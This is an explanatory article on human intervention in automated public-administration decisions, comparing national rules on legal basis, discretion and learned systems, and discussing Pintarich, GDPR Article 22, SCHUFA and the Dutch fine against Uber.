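# Human intervention in automated administrative decisions and the responsibility of algorithm developers

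## Automated decisions in public administration and the people behind them

Public authorities use software to make, or help make, decisions about benefits, taxes, permits and visas. Some of this software is artificial intelligence (AI), but much of it is ordinary code that applies written rules. Legislators have responded by requiring a person to take part in the decision, or at least to be available to review it. They have also required developers to make that human involvement possible and to answer for the software's defects.

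Human intervention is action by a person that can change the outcome of an individual case. For example, an official intervenes by opening a file, seeing that the software has misread a payslip and granting the benefit. Human oversight is the wider arrangement by which people monitor a system, check its outputs and can override or stop it. An authority can have extensive oversight, including dashboards, audits and a steering committee, without anyone opening an individual file.

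### What an administrative decision is

An administrative decision is a binding decision by a public authority in an individual case. *Automated Decision-making and Good Administration* (Røhl 2023), an interview study with 43 Danish government insiders, describes it as determining what is lawful for a specific person or firm. It may grant unemployment benefit, for example, or refuse permission to build a house. American lawyers call it an "adjudication" or an "order" and German lawyers a *Verwaltungsakt*, but the concept is much the same. An applicant refused a benefit, unlike one refused a bank loan, cannot apply to a competing provider.

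Because of that imbalance, the law attaches conditions. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2007)7 on good administration* (2007) sets them out. The Council is a human rights organisation of European states, separate from the EU, and its recommendations do not bind its members. The authority must have the power to decide the matter and must use that power only for the purpose for which it was given. Before taking a decision that directly harms someone's rights, it must normally let that person comment. It must give legal and factual reasons for the decision. The person must be able to challenge the decision in court, usually with the option of appealing inside the administration first. National laws contain similar lists. SIGMA's *Adequacy of the law(s) on administrative procedures to ensure good administration*, a checklist from a joint programme of the EU and the OECD, awards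 points to countries whose laws guarantee a hearing, access to one's own file, a stated legal basis, a statement of reasons and an appeal.

These demands are easier for an official to meet than for a program, because an official can listen to an excuse and can usually explain a refusal afterwards. The Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024), a handbook on administrative law, nevertheless holds that a decision an authority makes through an algorithm should count as if its officials had made it.

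### Fixed rules, learned scores and language models

How the software works determines what a person can usefully check. In fixed-rule software, a programmer writes out each rule, such as "refuse if the household's monthly income exceeds the limit". The same facts always produce the same result, and a specialist can trace the steps that led to it. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) point out in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that such software works best where the statute already has an if/then form. It works badly where the law leaves discretion (room to choose between lawful outcomes) by only listing interests for an official to weigh.

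A rule that people can read may still be wrong. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, cite the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California, which typically failed because rules were coded wrongly or the coding distorted the policy. They also describe a rule that rejects anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which looks neutral but may exclude women on maternity leave.

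A system that learns from data derives its decision rule from past cases, without anyone writing it. The developer supplies cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights until its scores fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The model then scores each new case, and somebody chooses the score above which the system raises a flag or recommends a refusal. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses in child welfare, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method, so auditors can see which facts raise a score. Even experts cannot do this with a large neural network, so they have to test how it responds to different cases. Both kinds of model can learn any unfairness in the cases they are trained on.

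Language models are also learned systems, but an outside company trains them on very large amounts of text, and an authority then uses them for tasks such as drafting letters or summarising files. Their fluency can make errors hard to spot. Rystrøm and colleagues describe New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Sceptical users of that public information service could at least look up the law. An error in a case file summary is harder to notice, because the official reads the summary instead of the file. If a language model writes the reasons for a refusal, they may sound convincing without reflecting the actual basis of the decision. Language models can also act as agents, which query databases and carry out a sequence of steps on their own. Estonia is upgrading its public-service chatbot, Bürokratt, in that direction.

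A single system may combine a fixed income test, a learned risk score and a language model that summarises correspondence.

### How much the software decides

The Dutch system of student grants, which Bovens and Zouridis traced over several decades, passed through most of the possible degrees of automation. At first, officials had a great deal of freedom in their decisions. One department head saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. Officials sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Arguments for human involvement tend to assume that officials will judge better than these did. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research on comparable agencies in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them.

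Dutch officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. By the early 1980s, the computer proposed a decision and the official pressed a button to accept it. Officials still had formal responsibility, but in practice they had very little left to do. This is a form of decision support, in which a system scores, sorts or recommends and an official formally decides. Røhl describes a range of such systems, with those that merely gather and present data at one end and those that suggest the outcome further along.

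After a new law of 1986, the button also disappeared. Staff typed in the forms, and the computer decided and printed the letter. A person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection, so the decision was fully automated, with review on request. Students who did not object, whether because the decision was right or because they could not understand the letter, never received a decision made by a person.

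The last degree is a fully automated decision without review, in which an objection is either processed by the same software or can only be taken to court. Few authorities would describe their own process this way, but the boundary between automation with and without review is not always clear. Dutch speeding fines also became fully automated in the 1990s, and drivers could still appeal to the public prosecutor. Under the older system, a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. By 2002 the law no longer allowed that, so the person reviewing the appeal had less power to change the outcome.

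### One application in an invented benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office receives 200,000 applications a year. Its system recommends refusing 15% of them, which is 30,000 a year, or 120 a day over 250 working days.

Three parties are involved. The developer is whoever builds the system, or has it built, and supplies it under their own name; here it is a software company. The authority is the public body that uses the system to make decisions, here the benefits office. (In the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, the developer is the "provider" and the authority is the "deployer".) The reviewer is the official who checks the system's output, before the decision or after a complaint. The developer and the authority can be the same body, as when an authority writes its own software. The Dutch student grants agency, for example, had system designers on its own staff. Development can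 also involve more than one firm. If the company has built its product on another firm's language model, neither firm controls the whole system.

One applicant is a cleaner with two part-time jobs. Her usual income is well under the limit, but in February one employer paid her four months of back pay at once. She applies in March.

1. She fills in the online form, which has a box for last month's income and no box for arrears. A clerk at the counter or on the helpline could make a note of the problem.
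2. The system fetches her wages from the tax authority. The figures match, so it raises no query. An official could still ask what the February payment was for.
3. The software compares February's income with the limit and recommends refusal. Nobody acts in her case at this moment. The people who mattered acted long before, when the designers decided that "income" means last month's pay.
4. The recommendation appears on a reviewer's screen. The reviewer can accept it, ask her for documents, or override it, which means departing from the system's output.
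5. The office writes that it intends to refuse and invites her to comment. She explains the arrears in a letter. An official could read the letter, or could read a language model's summary of it, in which the arrears may or may not appear.
6. An official signs the refusal and its reasons. This is the last chance to stop it before it takes effect.
7. She objects. A second official, who had no part in the refusal, can look at everything afresh and replace the decision.
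8. She goes to court, and a judge can annul it.

If the office uses the system as decision support, several people have a chance to notice the arrears before the refusal goes out. If it fully automates the decision and offers review on request, the first person to consider her case may be the one who handles her objection. Her benefit then depends on whether she understands the letter and has the energy to contest it. If the office offers no review, she has to challenge the refusal in court.

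An analyst who never sees the cleaner's file could also help her by noticing that applicants with irregular wages do unusually badly and having the income rule changed. This is a form of oversight, and it may do more good than any single override. If only one in a hundred of the recommended refusals rests on this mistake, the rule harms 300 people a year. But changing the rule helps the cleaner only if the office also reopens her case.

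### Who must act, and who must answer

A process like this one raises the legal questions of who must act in the individual case and who is responsible when the result is wrong.

The first question entered EU law through data protection. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a directive on personal data in July 1990, followed by its *Amended proposal for a Council Directive on the protection of individuals* (1992). The Commission feared that automated decisions would let institutions judge people entirely by the data they held on them, leaving those people no way to influence the outcome. It also feared that officials might give software output too much weight because it looks objective, and stop exercising judgement. Researchers now call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without looking for contrary evidence.

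One remedy for the first fear, that nobody considers the applicant's situation, is to require a person to take part in the decision. The second fear complicates this remedy, because a person can take part and still only press the button, as Dutch grants officials did in the early 1980s. This is why the legal test of meaningful human involvement asks whether someone's part in a decision was real or a formality.

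The second question arose because the power to decide had moved away from officials. When officials made the decisions, a citizen who wanted to know who was responsible could start with the signature. Bovens and Zouridis argued that system designers had inherited the officials' discretion, because somebody has to settle what a vague statutory term means before a computer can apply it. The designers of the student grants system coded one interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, which the administrative court later rejected. A misreading in code affects everyone with the same facts, not just the people whose cases one official handles, which is how Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, Robodebt, could do so much damage.

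Rystrøm and colleagues write that blame could fall on the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system or the vendor that built it. They also cite a warning about "moral crumple zones", in which the blame falls on a person who had little control over what the system did. This could easily happen to the reviewer in the benefits office, who receives 120 recommended refusals a day and did not write the income rule.

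According to the Council of Europe handbook, the authority remains liable for the system's performance and decisions, even if it bought the system from someone else, and must still give reasons. The cleaner therefore does not have to work out whether her problem began with the company's programmers, the office's instructions to them or the reviewer's haste. The office and the company are left to settle between themselves who should have caught the mistake and who pays for it.

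## Deciding whether a decision may be automated at all

An authority that wants to automate a decision has three questions to work through, ideally before it signs a contract with a developer.

1. Does a law let this authority issue this kind of decision without an official? If not, it can use the software only as decision support.
2. Does the decision involve discretion? Someone has to go through the statute condition by condition and mark each place where an official chooses, weighs or estimates.
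3. Does the system apply rules that people wrote, or rules that it derived from past cases?

Few countries ask all three, and they draw the lines in different places.

### Finding a legal basis

Automated decisions need a legal basis partly because of an old rule about delegation. A minister or official who is given a power by statute may not pass it on unless the statute allows it. Daly, in *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, suggests that concern about this rule explains why some UK and Canadian statutes provide for the use of computers. The UK's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make the minister's decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Daly doubts that such clauses achieve much, since the authority must still meet every other requirement of administrative law. EU data protection law is a further reason for a legal basis, since it restricts decisions based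 solely on automated processing unless, for example, a law authorises them.

Germany's general rule, which Ludwigs and Velling date to 1 January 2017, is section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act. According to Lexmea's online edition of the Act, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The authority therefore needs a separate provision that permits automation for its type of decision. For example, under Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, regional broadcasters may issue broadcasting fee notices fully automatically, again only where there is no discretion or margin of assessment.

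Germany is revising the Act, but the government's January 2026 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (Bundesregierung, 2026), left section 35a unchanged. Parliament passed the law in May and June, with new rules that let e-mail replace signed paper. According to the *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (Bundesregierung, 2026), ministers also want a bill by the end of 2026 that would make deemed approval the normal case. A permit would then usually count as granted once the authority missed its deadline, without a decision by a person or a machine.

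Sweden, by contrast, put a general permission for automated decisions into its Administrative Procedure Act in 2018, so an authority there does not need a separate provision for each type of decision. Austria may also adopt a general rule. A draft published by the Austrian Parliament would introduce fully automated written decisions into the general law on administrative procedure and the law on administrative penalties.

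### Pintarich: the letter that was not a decision

An Australian tax case shows what can happen when the legal status of a computer's output is unsettled. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer in Hobart spoke to both men and then typed figures into a template for bulk letters. The system produced and sent a letter that the officer had not read. It offered to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this sum as including interest. Pintarich paid in full on that date.

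In May 2016 the office decided to waive only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the letter had already waived it and that the office could not decide the same matter twice. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges agreed with Pintarich that the letter offered to settle the whole debt, but he lost by two votes to one. The majority held that making a decision generally requires both a mental process and an outward act. The officer had never considered whether to waive the interest, and wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. The computer-generated letter had therefore not involved "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" (quoted in Daly). In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

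Justice Kerr dissented. According to LegalWise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, he mainly objected that officials should not be able to disown what they have put in writing by claiming they were thinking something else. He also found it artificial to hold the ATO to the letter's payment arrangement but treat its waiver as having no effect.

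The case is narrower than it may sound, because the judges did not have to consider a system that a statute had set up to issue decisions. A person triggered the letter and had not meant what it promised. Daly notes that statutory authorisation would undercut the majority's reasoning. Without such authorisation, the reasoning creates problems for anyone who receives a fully automated decision, because nobody goes through a mental process in the individual case. An authority could grant a benefit, find the grant inconvenient and argue that it had never decided anything. A person whose application was automatically refused might find that there was no decision to challenge. A good legal basis should therefore permit the use of the system and also state that its output counts as the authority's own decision.

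### Looking for discretion

German law distinguishes two kinds of room for judgement, and section 35a does not allow a decision to be fully automated if it involves either. Discretion (*Ermessen*) concerns the outcome, as when an authority "may" order the owner to demolish an illegal building but does not have to. A margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) concerns whether a condition is met, as with an examiner's mark, where courts mostly accept the official's judgement. Most vague terms in German statutes create no such margin, because the courts decide what the terms mean. Section 35a could therefore allow automated decisions on a benefit that depends on whether the rent is "appropriate", although somebody would still have to define "appropriate" for the computer.

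Finland's test is broader. *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025) describes the chapter that parliament added to the Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. An authority may automate a decision if nothing in the case requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. An official could assess the one condition that needs judgement and leave the calculation and the letter to the system. If the person objects, an official normally has to reconsider the case, because Finland generally forbids authorities to automate the administrative review of a decision, with narrow exceptions in areas such as tax.

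Hungary also sets conditions on the facts of the case. As Mäntylä and colleagues explain, an authority there may automate a decision on a paper application only if it has all the data when the application arrives, the decision needs no deliberation and no other party has an opposing interest. A building permit application disputed by a neighbour would fail the last condition even if the building rules were purely arithmetical. The authority must issue an automated decision within 24 hours, compared with 60 days for a full procedure. Where the law excludes an appeal, the applicant can instead ask the authority, within five days, to re-examine the case in a full procedure. Excluding appeals in this way would breach Finland's constitution.

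South Korea's test resembles Germany's. Under Article 20 of its General Act on Public Administration, enacted in 2021, an authority may use a fully automated system to issue a decision if an Act provides for it and the decision involves no discretion.

Sweden's general permission contains no such limit. Mäntylä and colleagues report that Swedish courts have not yet dealt with restrictions on automated decisions, so it is unclear how far the permission extends. One defence of the Swedish approach is that special rules are unnecessary because the ordinary duties of good administration apply however an authority decides. Swedish supervisory bodies have nevertheless found problems specific to automated procedures, such as in how authorities assess the risk of discrimination.

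### Fixed rules or learned ones

Finland is the strictest country here. Software may issue a decision only if it follows fixed rules, so people must have defined every condition that leads to the outcome. Markku Suksi, a Finnish legal scholar cited by Mäntylä and colleagues, notes that authorities may still use machine learning to assist officials.

This caution stems partly from the Finnish constitution, which makes each civil servant personally liable for what he or she does in office. The immigration service proposed to make the manager of its services liable for all automated decisions, but parliament's Constitutional Law Committee called this formal and artificial. The tax administration assigned liability to "process owners", and the Parliamentary Ombudsman objected on similar grounds. The 2023 reform therefore requires an authority to record who prepares, approves and checks an automated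 process, and to document the rules clearly enough to prove that they are lawful. Staff who do this work without being civil servants, including some who build and maintain the systems, bear the same criminal liability as civil servants. An authority would struggle to name the official who approved a weight set by a training procedure, whereas it can do so for a written rule.

Germany and South Korea do not draw this line. Germany's Section 35a refers to "automatic" means of any kind, and Mäntylä and colleagues read it as covering systems that learn from data, with some loss of predictability. The South Korean article expressly includes systems that use AI. An authority can use a learned model without breaching a ban on discretion, for example if the model only sorts documents before a fixed rule determines the result. But if the law fully determines the outcome, an authority seems to have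 little reason to use a model to estimate it from past cases.

France restricts the use of self-learning algorithms whether or not a decision involves discretion. In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether statutes comply with the constitution, upheld a law that let authorities base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. It did so on the understanding that the authority defines the rules and criteria in advance. The authority must also control the system well enough to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in his or her case. The Council concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

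Mäntylä and colleagues reasonably describe the French position as quite restrictive, but it does not ban machine learning. An authority could train a model, freeze it, test it and approve each new version, so that the model would not revise its own rules. The duty to explain is the bigger obstacle. An authority can probably meet it for a short scoring formula like Allegheny County's, but not for a large neural network.

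### Italy: the person remains solely responsible

In Italy, Article 14 of Law 132/2025, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), allows public administrations to use AI only to support their decision-making. They must respect the autonomy and decision-making power of the human decision-maker, who "remains solely responsible" for the decision and the procedure. People affected must be able to learn how the AI works and trace where the authority used it.

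The law takes its definition of AI from the EU's AI Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce an output. A program that only applies rules written by people will usually fall outside that definition. In practice, Italy and Finland may therefore reach similar results, with both allowing fixed-rule programs but not machine-learning systems to issue decisions.

Article 14 is weaker than its wording on responsibility suggests. The next article, on courts, reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. Article 14 doesn't list any decisions reserved to the official or set a minimum for what the official must check. It requires authorities to take technical, organisational and training measures so that staff use AI responsibly, but they must do so with their existing money and staff. An official could therefore be solely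 responsible for the output of a system that someone else designed, with no extra time to examine it.

### Spain and Galicia: regulating the design

Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015 covers any act in an administrative procedure that an authority carries out entirely by electronic means, without a public employee's direct involvement. Before using such a system, the authority must designate the bodies in charge of its specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control, and where appropriate of auditing the system and its source code. It must also name the body responsible when somebody challenges a decision. Article 41 does not make automation depend on whether a decision involves discretion, and it does not distinguish between fixed and learned rules.

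Galicia, in north-western Spain, passed an AI law in April 2025, a few weeks after the Spanish government approved a first draft of a national law. The Comunidad Autónoma de Galicia's *Ley 2/2025, de 2 de abril* (2025) applies to the regional administration and its public bodies, and it is unusually specific about what happens before an automated system handles its first case.

An AI system may issue a decision by itself if the decision requires no subjective assessment and no legal interpretation. If it requires either, the region may automate it only under two conditions. The competent body must first approve instructions that define, in detail and unambiguously, the ordinary cases the system will handle. The region's technology body must then prepare a design that follows those instructions, prevents unsupervised changes to how the system works, and gives people simple information with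 which to understand and question the result. A later article permits automated discretionary decisions "exceptionally", where officials have already exercised all the discretion through the system's design, once for everyone.

Galicia's law also has several rules on human supervision:

- Where AI only supports a decision, its output has no legal effect until the head of the competent body validates it. The region must also take measures against bias on the part of the body that decides.
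- The rules for each automated procedure must state when, how and to what extent people intervene.
- If the effects would be irreversible or hard to reverse, or could endanger someone's life or physical or psychosocial integrity, a person must make the final decision.
- Anyone facing a decision with legal or similarly significant effects may demand that a public employee take part.
- If the region detects a possible malfunction, it must turn to human review immediately.

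The law divides the work of designing a system between two bodies. The department that wants the system defines the problem and later tests whether the system performs as expected. A technical body sets the specifications, supervises the training and switches the system on. Both write a project report, including an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, and send it to a regional AI office. If nobody approves the project within two months, it counts as refused. AI commissioners with technical, legal and ethical knowledge supervise design and use, and they have two months to tell a person who complains whether they will act.

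The region must draw up standard clauses for its contracts with outside suppliers. These clauses must require developers to keep event logs, build interfaces that let people supervise the system effectively, and explain how it reached a particular result. They must also specify who is responsible for which errors. The region itself compensates citizens for all damage its AI systems cause, however autonomous those systems are, and may then claim against the supplier.

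### The answers side by side

| Place | Legal basis for full automation | Decisions with discretion | Learned systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A specific provision for the type of decision | No | Section 35a sets no bar |
| Finland | General Act, since 2023 | Only if an official has already done the case-by-case part | No, but they may assist officials |
| Hungary | General Act plus rules for each sector | No | No separate bar in the general Act |
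| Sweden | General Act, since 2018 | No limit in the Act | No limit in the Act |
| South Korea | An Act that provides for it | No | Yes |
| France | Data protection statute, with conditions | Authority must define the criteria in advance | Not as sole basis if they revise their own rules without control |
| Italy | None for AI under article 14, which limits it to support | AI may only support the official | May only support the official |
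| Spain (national) | General Act of 2015 | No limit in article 41 | No limit in article 41 |
| Galicia | Regional law of 2025, building on the national Act | Exceptionally, if the design has used up the discretion | Yes, with controls on unsupervised changes where the decision needs assessment |

Australia does not fit into the table, since *Pintarich* settled what a decision is and not when an authority may automate one.

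### A parking fine, a housing benefit and a residence permit

Suppose a city wants cameras to issue parking fines. It needs a legal provision that lets it do so without an official, as Hungary has for certain road traffic fines. If the statute sets a fixed sum for overstaying, issuing the fine requires no discretion. If the statute also lets the city waive the fine in an emergency, the city can automate the fines and leave the waivers to an official. The rule that compares the minutes parked with the limit is fixed, but the software that reads the number plates has almost certainly learned from images. This could be a problem in Finland, where machine learning is allowed to assist, but in this case its reading of the plate determines who pays. It would be legally safer for an official to look at every photograph before the fine is sent.

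Deciding a housing benefit claim usually requires both figures and judgement. A system can fetch and compare income, household size and rent. Whether two flatmates are living as a couple, or whether a refusal would cause exceptional hardship, is harder to reduce to a number. The authority can let the system grant the benefit when every condition depends only on figures, and have officials handle the remaining applications. In Finland, an official could also settle the question about the flatmates and let the system finish the case. If the authority adds a machine-learned score to flag suspicious applications, it should treat the score as decision support and check how much weight officials give it.

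In Germany, Finland, Hungary and South Korea, the decision on a residence permit that an authority *may* grant on humanitarian grounds cannot be automated, because it involves discretion. Sweden's Act contains no such bar. Galicia does not issue residence permits, but rules like its own would require a person to make the final decision, because removal from the country is hard to reverse. In Italy, AI could prepare the file.

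An authority can also automate only the favourable part of such a process. Daly describes how Canada sorts applications for temporary residence visas. The system automatically approves the eligibility of simple cases and sends the more complex ones to officers, so nobody receives an automated refusal. But officers who see only the complex files may become stricter with them, and a court reviewing a refusal would find nothing about this in the record.

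### What the discretion test catches and what it misses

Asking whether a decision involves discretion is a useful test because a lawyer can largely answer the question from the statute, before anyone has spent money on software. The test also keeps officials where they are most useful, in decisions that require listening to somebody and weighing competing interests. Where the law leaves no choice, an official may add little except delay and inconsistency. The Finnish government argued that fixed-rule automation can promote equality because the system treats all similar cases the same way.

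A rule can appear to leave no choice because a programmer has already made the choice. In the invented benefits office, the statute behind the cleaner's refusal might set an income limit and leave no discretion about it, but someone still chose to count one month's pay rather than an average over three or twelve months. Finnish researchers cited by Mäntylä and colleagues add that it is often hard to tell whether a statutory phrase allows discretion, and that authorities have some freedom to decide which cases count as routine.

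Finland's duty to document the rules lets other people find the choice and dispute it. Galicia goes further by having the competent body approve the instructions before the technical body designs the system. In the cleaner's case, a responsible official would have had to sign a page stating that income means last month's pay, and might have asked about arrears. Prior approval is probably the most useful precaution an authority can copy, whatever its national law requires.

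This solves only part of the problem, because legislators often grant discretion precisely for situations that nobody foresaw, and designers cannot exercise that discretion in advance. Galicia's answer is to automate only ordinary cases, but the system then has to detect the unusual ones. The cleaner's application, for example, looked ordinary because the form had no box for arrears.

The test also focuses on the law and can miss problems with the facts. A statute may leave no choice about the consequences of living with a partner, even when the evidence about who lives with whom is unclear. Hungary's conditions about complete data and opposing parties partly address this problem, but they do not help if the data are complete but wrong.

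A government can abolish discretion that prevents automation, as the Netherlands did with appeals against speeding fines. A process can therefore pass the test for automation because the law has become harsher.

Some legislators consider how severe a decision's effects are, either alongside or instead of whether it involves discretion. Canada's federal directive on automated decisions requires a person to make the final decision in high-impact cases, and Galicia has a rule about effects that are hard to reverse. This approach catches some harmful decisions that involve no discretion, but it can miss others. Daly suggests that Australia's Robodebt scheme might not have counted as high-impact under the Canadian directive, because the authority could reverse its decisions.

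The largest gap in these bans on automating discretionary decisions is decision support, because all of them apply only when no official takes part. An authority that fails the test can often keep the same software and formally comply by having an official sign each decision, which helps the applicant only if the official does more than sign.

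## Telling whether a person really took part in the decision

Under EU data protection law, a refusal that an official signs without considering it still counts as solely automated. It is unlawful if no law allowed the authority to automate that kind of decision. Data protection law therefore covers some cases that the bans on automating discretionary decisions do not.

The rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It protects only individuals, so the cleaner can rely on it, but a building firm denied a permit cannot.

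### What Article 22 prohibits

In *Explaining automated decision-making*, an article on the trade news site PPC Land, Rijo (2026) divides Article 22 into three conditions: a decision has been made about someone, automated processing alone produced it, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22 prohibits any decision that meets all three, unless an exception applies.

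Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Article 29 Working Party, a former group of EU data protection authorities, interpreted this in its 2017 guidelines as a prohibition rather than a right that people have to claim. On that view, an office can breach the article even if no applicant complains.

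The condition about effects rarely causes difficulty in public administration. A decision on welfare benefits or housing has a legal effect, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local councils. That should include favourable decisions, because a grant also changes someone's legal position. If the benefits office wants its software to approve the other 170,000 applications without an official, it needs permission for the approvals as well as the refusals.

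The words "similarly significant" matter more for steps that fall short of a formal decision. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. A fraud flag probably counts as similarly significant if it stops someone's payments for two months while the file waits for an investigator, but probably not if it only moves the file up the investigator's queue.

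If "solely" in Article 22 meant that nobody had touched the case, any authority could avoid the article by employing someone to press a key. The Working Party therefore required human involvement to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", as quoted by Shoosmiths, and said the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An office can check authority and competence in advance from the reviewer's job description and training, but whether the involvement was meaningful depends on what the reviewer did in the individual case. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the Dutch data protection authority argued in a 2025 draft that reviewers must also use their power to overrule the system when a case calls for it.

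An Austrian court has looked at the arrangements around the individual decision. Shoosmiths list the features that counted against a finding of solely automated processing:

- training for advisers in making their own assessment
- routine human scrutiny of the results
- record keeping
- discussion of the outcome with the person concerned
- a right to independent review
- moderation of the decisions taken

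An authority could use this as a checklist when it designs a process, but it could have all six items on paper and still have reviewers who accept everything the system recommends.

The involvement also has to concern an individual case. Shoosmiths consider council staff who give an AI tool feedback during training, staff who sit on a board that decides which tools to use, and staff who correct a tool's outputs while delivering a service. Only the last group is potentially taking part in a decision about a particular resident. Even thorough oversight by the board does not stop the decisions that follow from being solely automated.

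### The exception that authorities use

Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has given explicit consent. The contract and consent exceptions rarely suit a public authority. The cleaner has no contract with the benefits office, and her consent would mean little because no other office can pay her the benefit.

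That leaves authorisation by law, which must come with safeguards for the people affected. A statute that permits full automation, such as those in Finland or Hungary, can provide this authorisation as well as the power to decide. The conditions are stricter for special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity, where the authority needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest. A disability benefit is therefore harder to automate than a parking fine.

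An authority with valid authorisation to automate a decision does not need a human reviewer to comply with Article 22(1), and it gains no legal advantage by pretending to have one. Whether human involvement is meaningful matters most when an authority lacks that authorisation, often because the decision involves discretion. If its officials only sign what the system produces, the authority has issued automated decisions that no law permits.

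### When the score is the decision

Many tools only produce a score, and someone else decides what to do with it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, for example, calculates how likely people are to meet their obligations and supplies the result to banks and other businesses. Such a bureau can argue that it decides nothing, while the bank can argue that its own staff made the decision. If both arguments succeeded, nobody would be responsible under Article 22 for the step that mattered most.

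In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision when the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it. As Rijo notes, this brought credit bureaus as well as lenders under Article 22.

For public authorities, the closest parallel is a developer that runs a scoring service and sends the authority a score for each applicant. If officials draw strongly on that score, the developer may itself be making automated decisions, and it will need an exception that covers them. Describing the product as "advisory" in a contract does not rule this out, because the test depends on how officials use the score. The developer therefore has a reason to find out how its customers use it.

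When the authority runs the tool itself, no second organisation is involved, but the reasoning probably still applies. The authority would have to show that its officials weighed the score against what else they knew about the applicant. The case for an exception is weakest when a threshold turns the score directly into a recommended refusal and the official sees little else.

It is hard to tell from the acceptance rate alone whether officials draw strongly on a score. Suppose the reviewers in the benefits office accept 29,700 of the 30,000 recommended refusals, or 99%. They may not be checking the cases, or the recommendations may nearly always be right. The rate is a reason to investigate, but the office also needs to know what reviewers did when the file contained evidence against the recommendation.

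### Uber: no person at all

The largest recent case on Article 22 involves a private company. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022.

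Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. If it detected possible fraud, such as unnecessary detours to raise the fare, it temporarily blocked the driver's account. Low ratings also led to a temporary block, and persistently low ones to a permanent block. *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the Dutch authority as saying, "There was no human assessment here." The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

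CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that worked on the case, explains that the blocks were significant because drivers with blocked accounts could not take rides or earn money through Uber. This applied to temporary blocks too, which suggests that an authority that automatically stops someone's benefit payments cannot avoid Article 22 by calling this a "suspension".

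Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. According to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber told Reuters that its policies included human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

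The case is more useful on when a person must review a decision than on how to tell a real review from a token one, because the authority found no review at all. The authority's deputy chair said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. An opportunity to complain afterwards is a safeguard that the GDPR separately requires in many cases, but it does not make the original decision any less automated, so the benefits office could not defend an automatic refusal by pointing to the official who handles objections.

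### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, its package to simplify EU digital law. According to PPC Land, the proposal would have replaced the individual right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It also stated that an organisation may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under that text.

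The proposal then went to the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate. The Council presidency's first compromise draft deleted the change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports this with approval in its *Assessment of the first draft*.

The deletion did not last. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April on the second compromise draft, reports that several governments had asked for the issue to come back. The new draft amends Article 22 but keeps the prohibition, the reference to an individual right and all three exceptions. The main clarification, in the preamble, is that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could also have made it.

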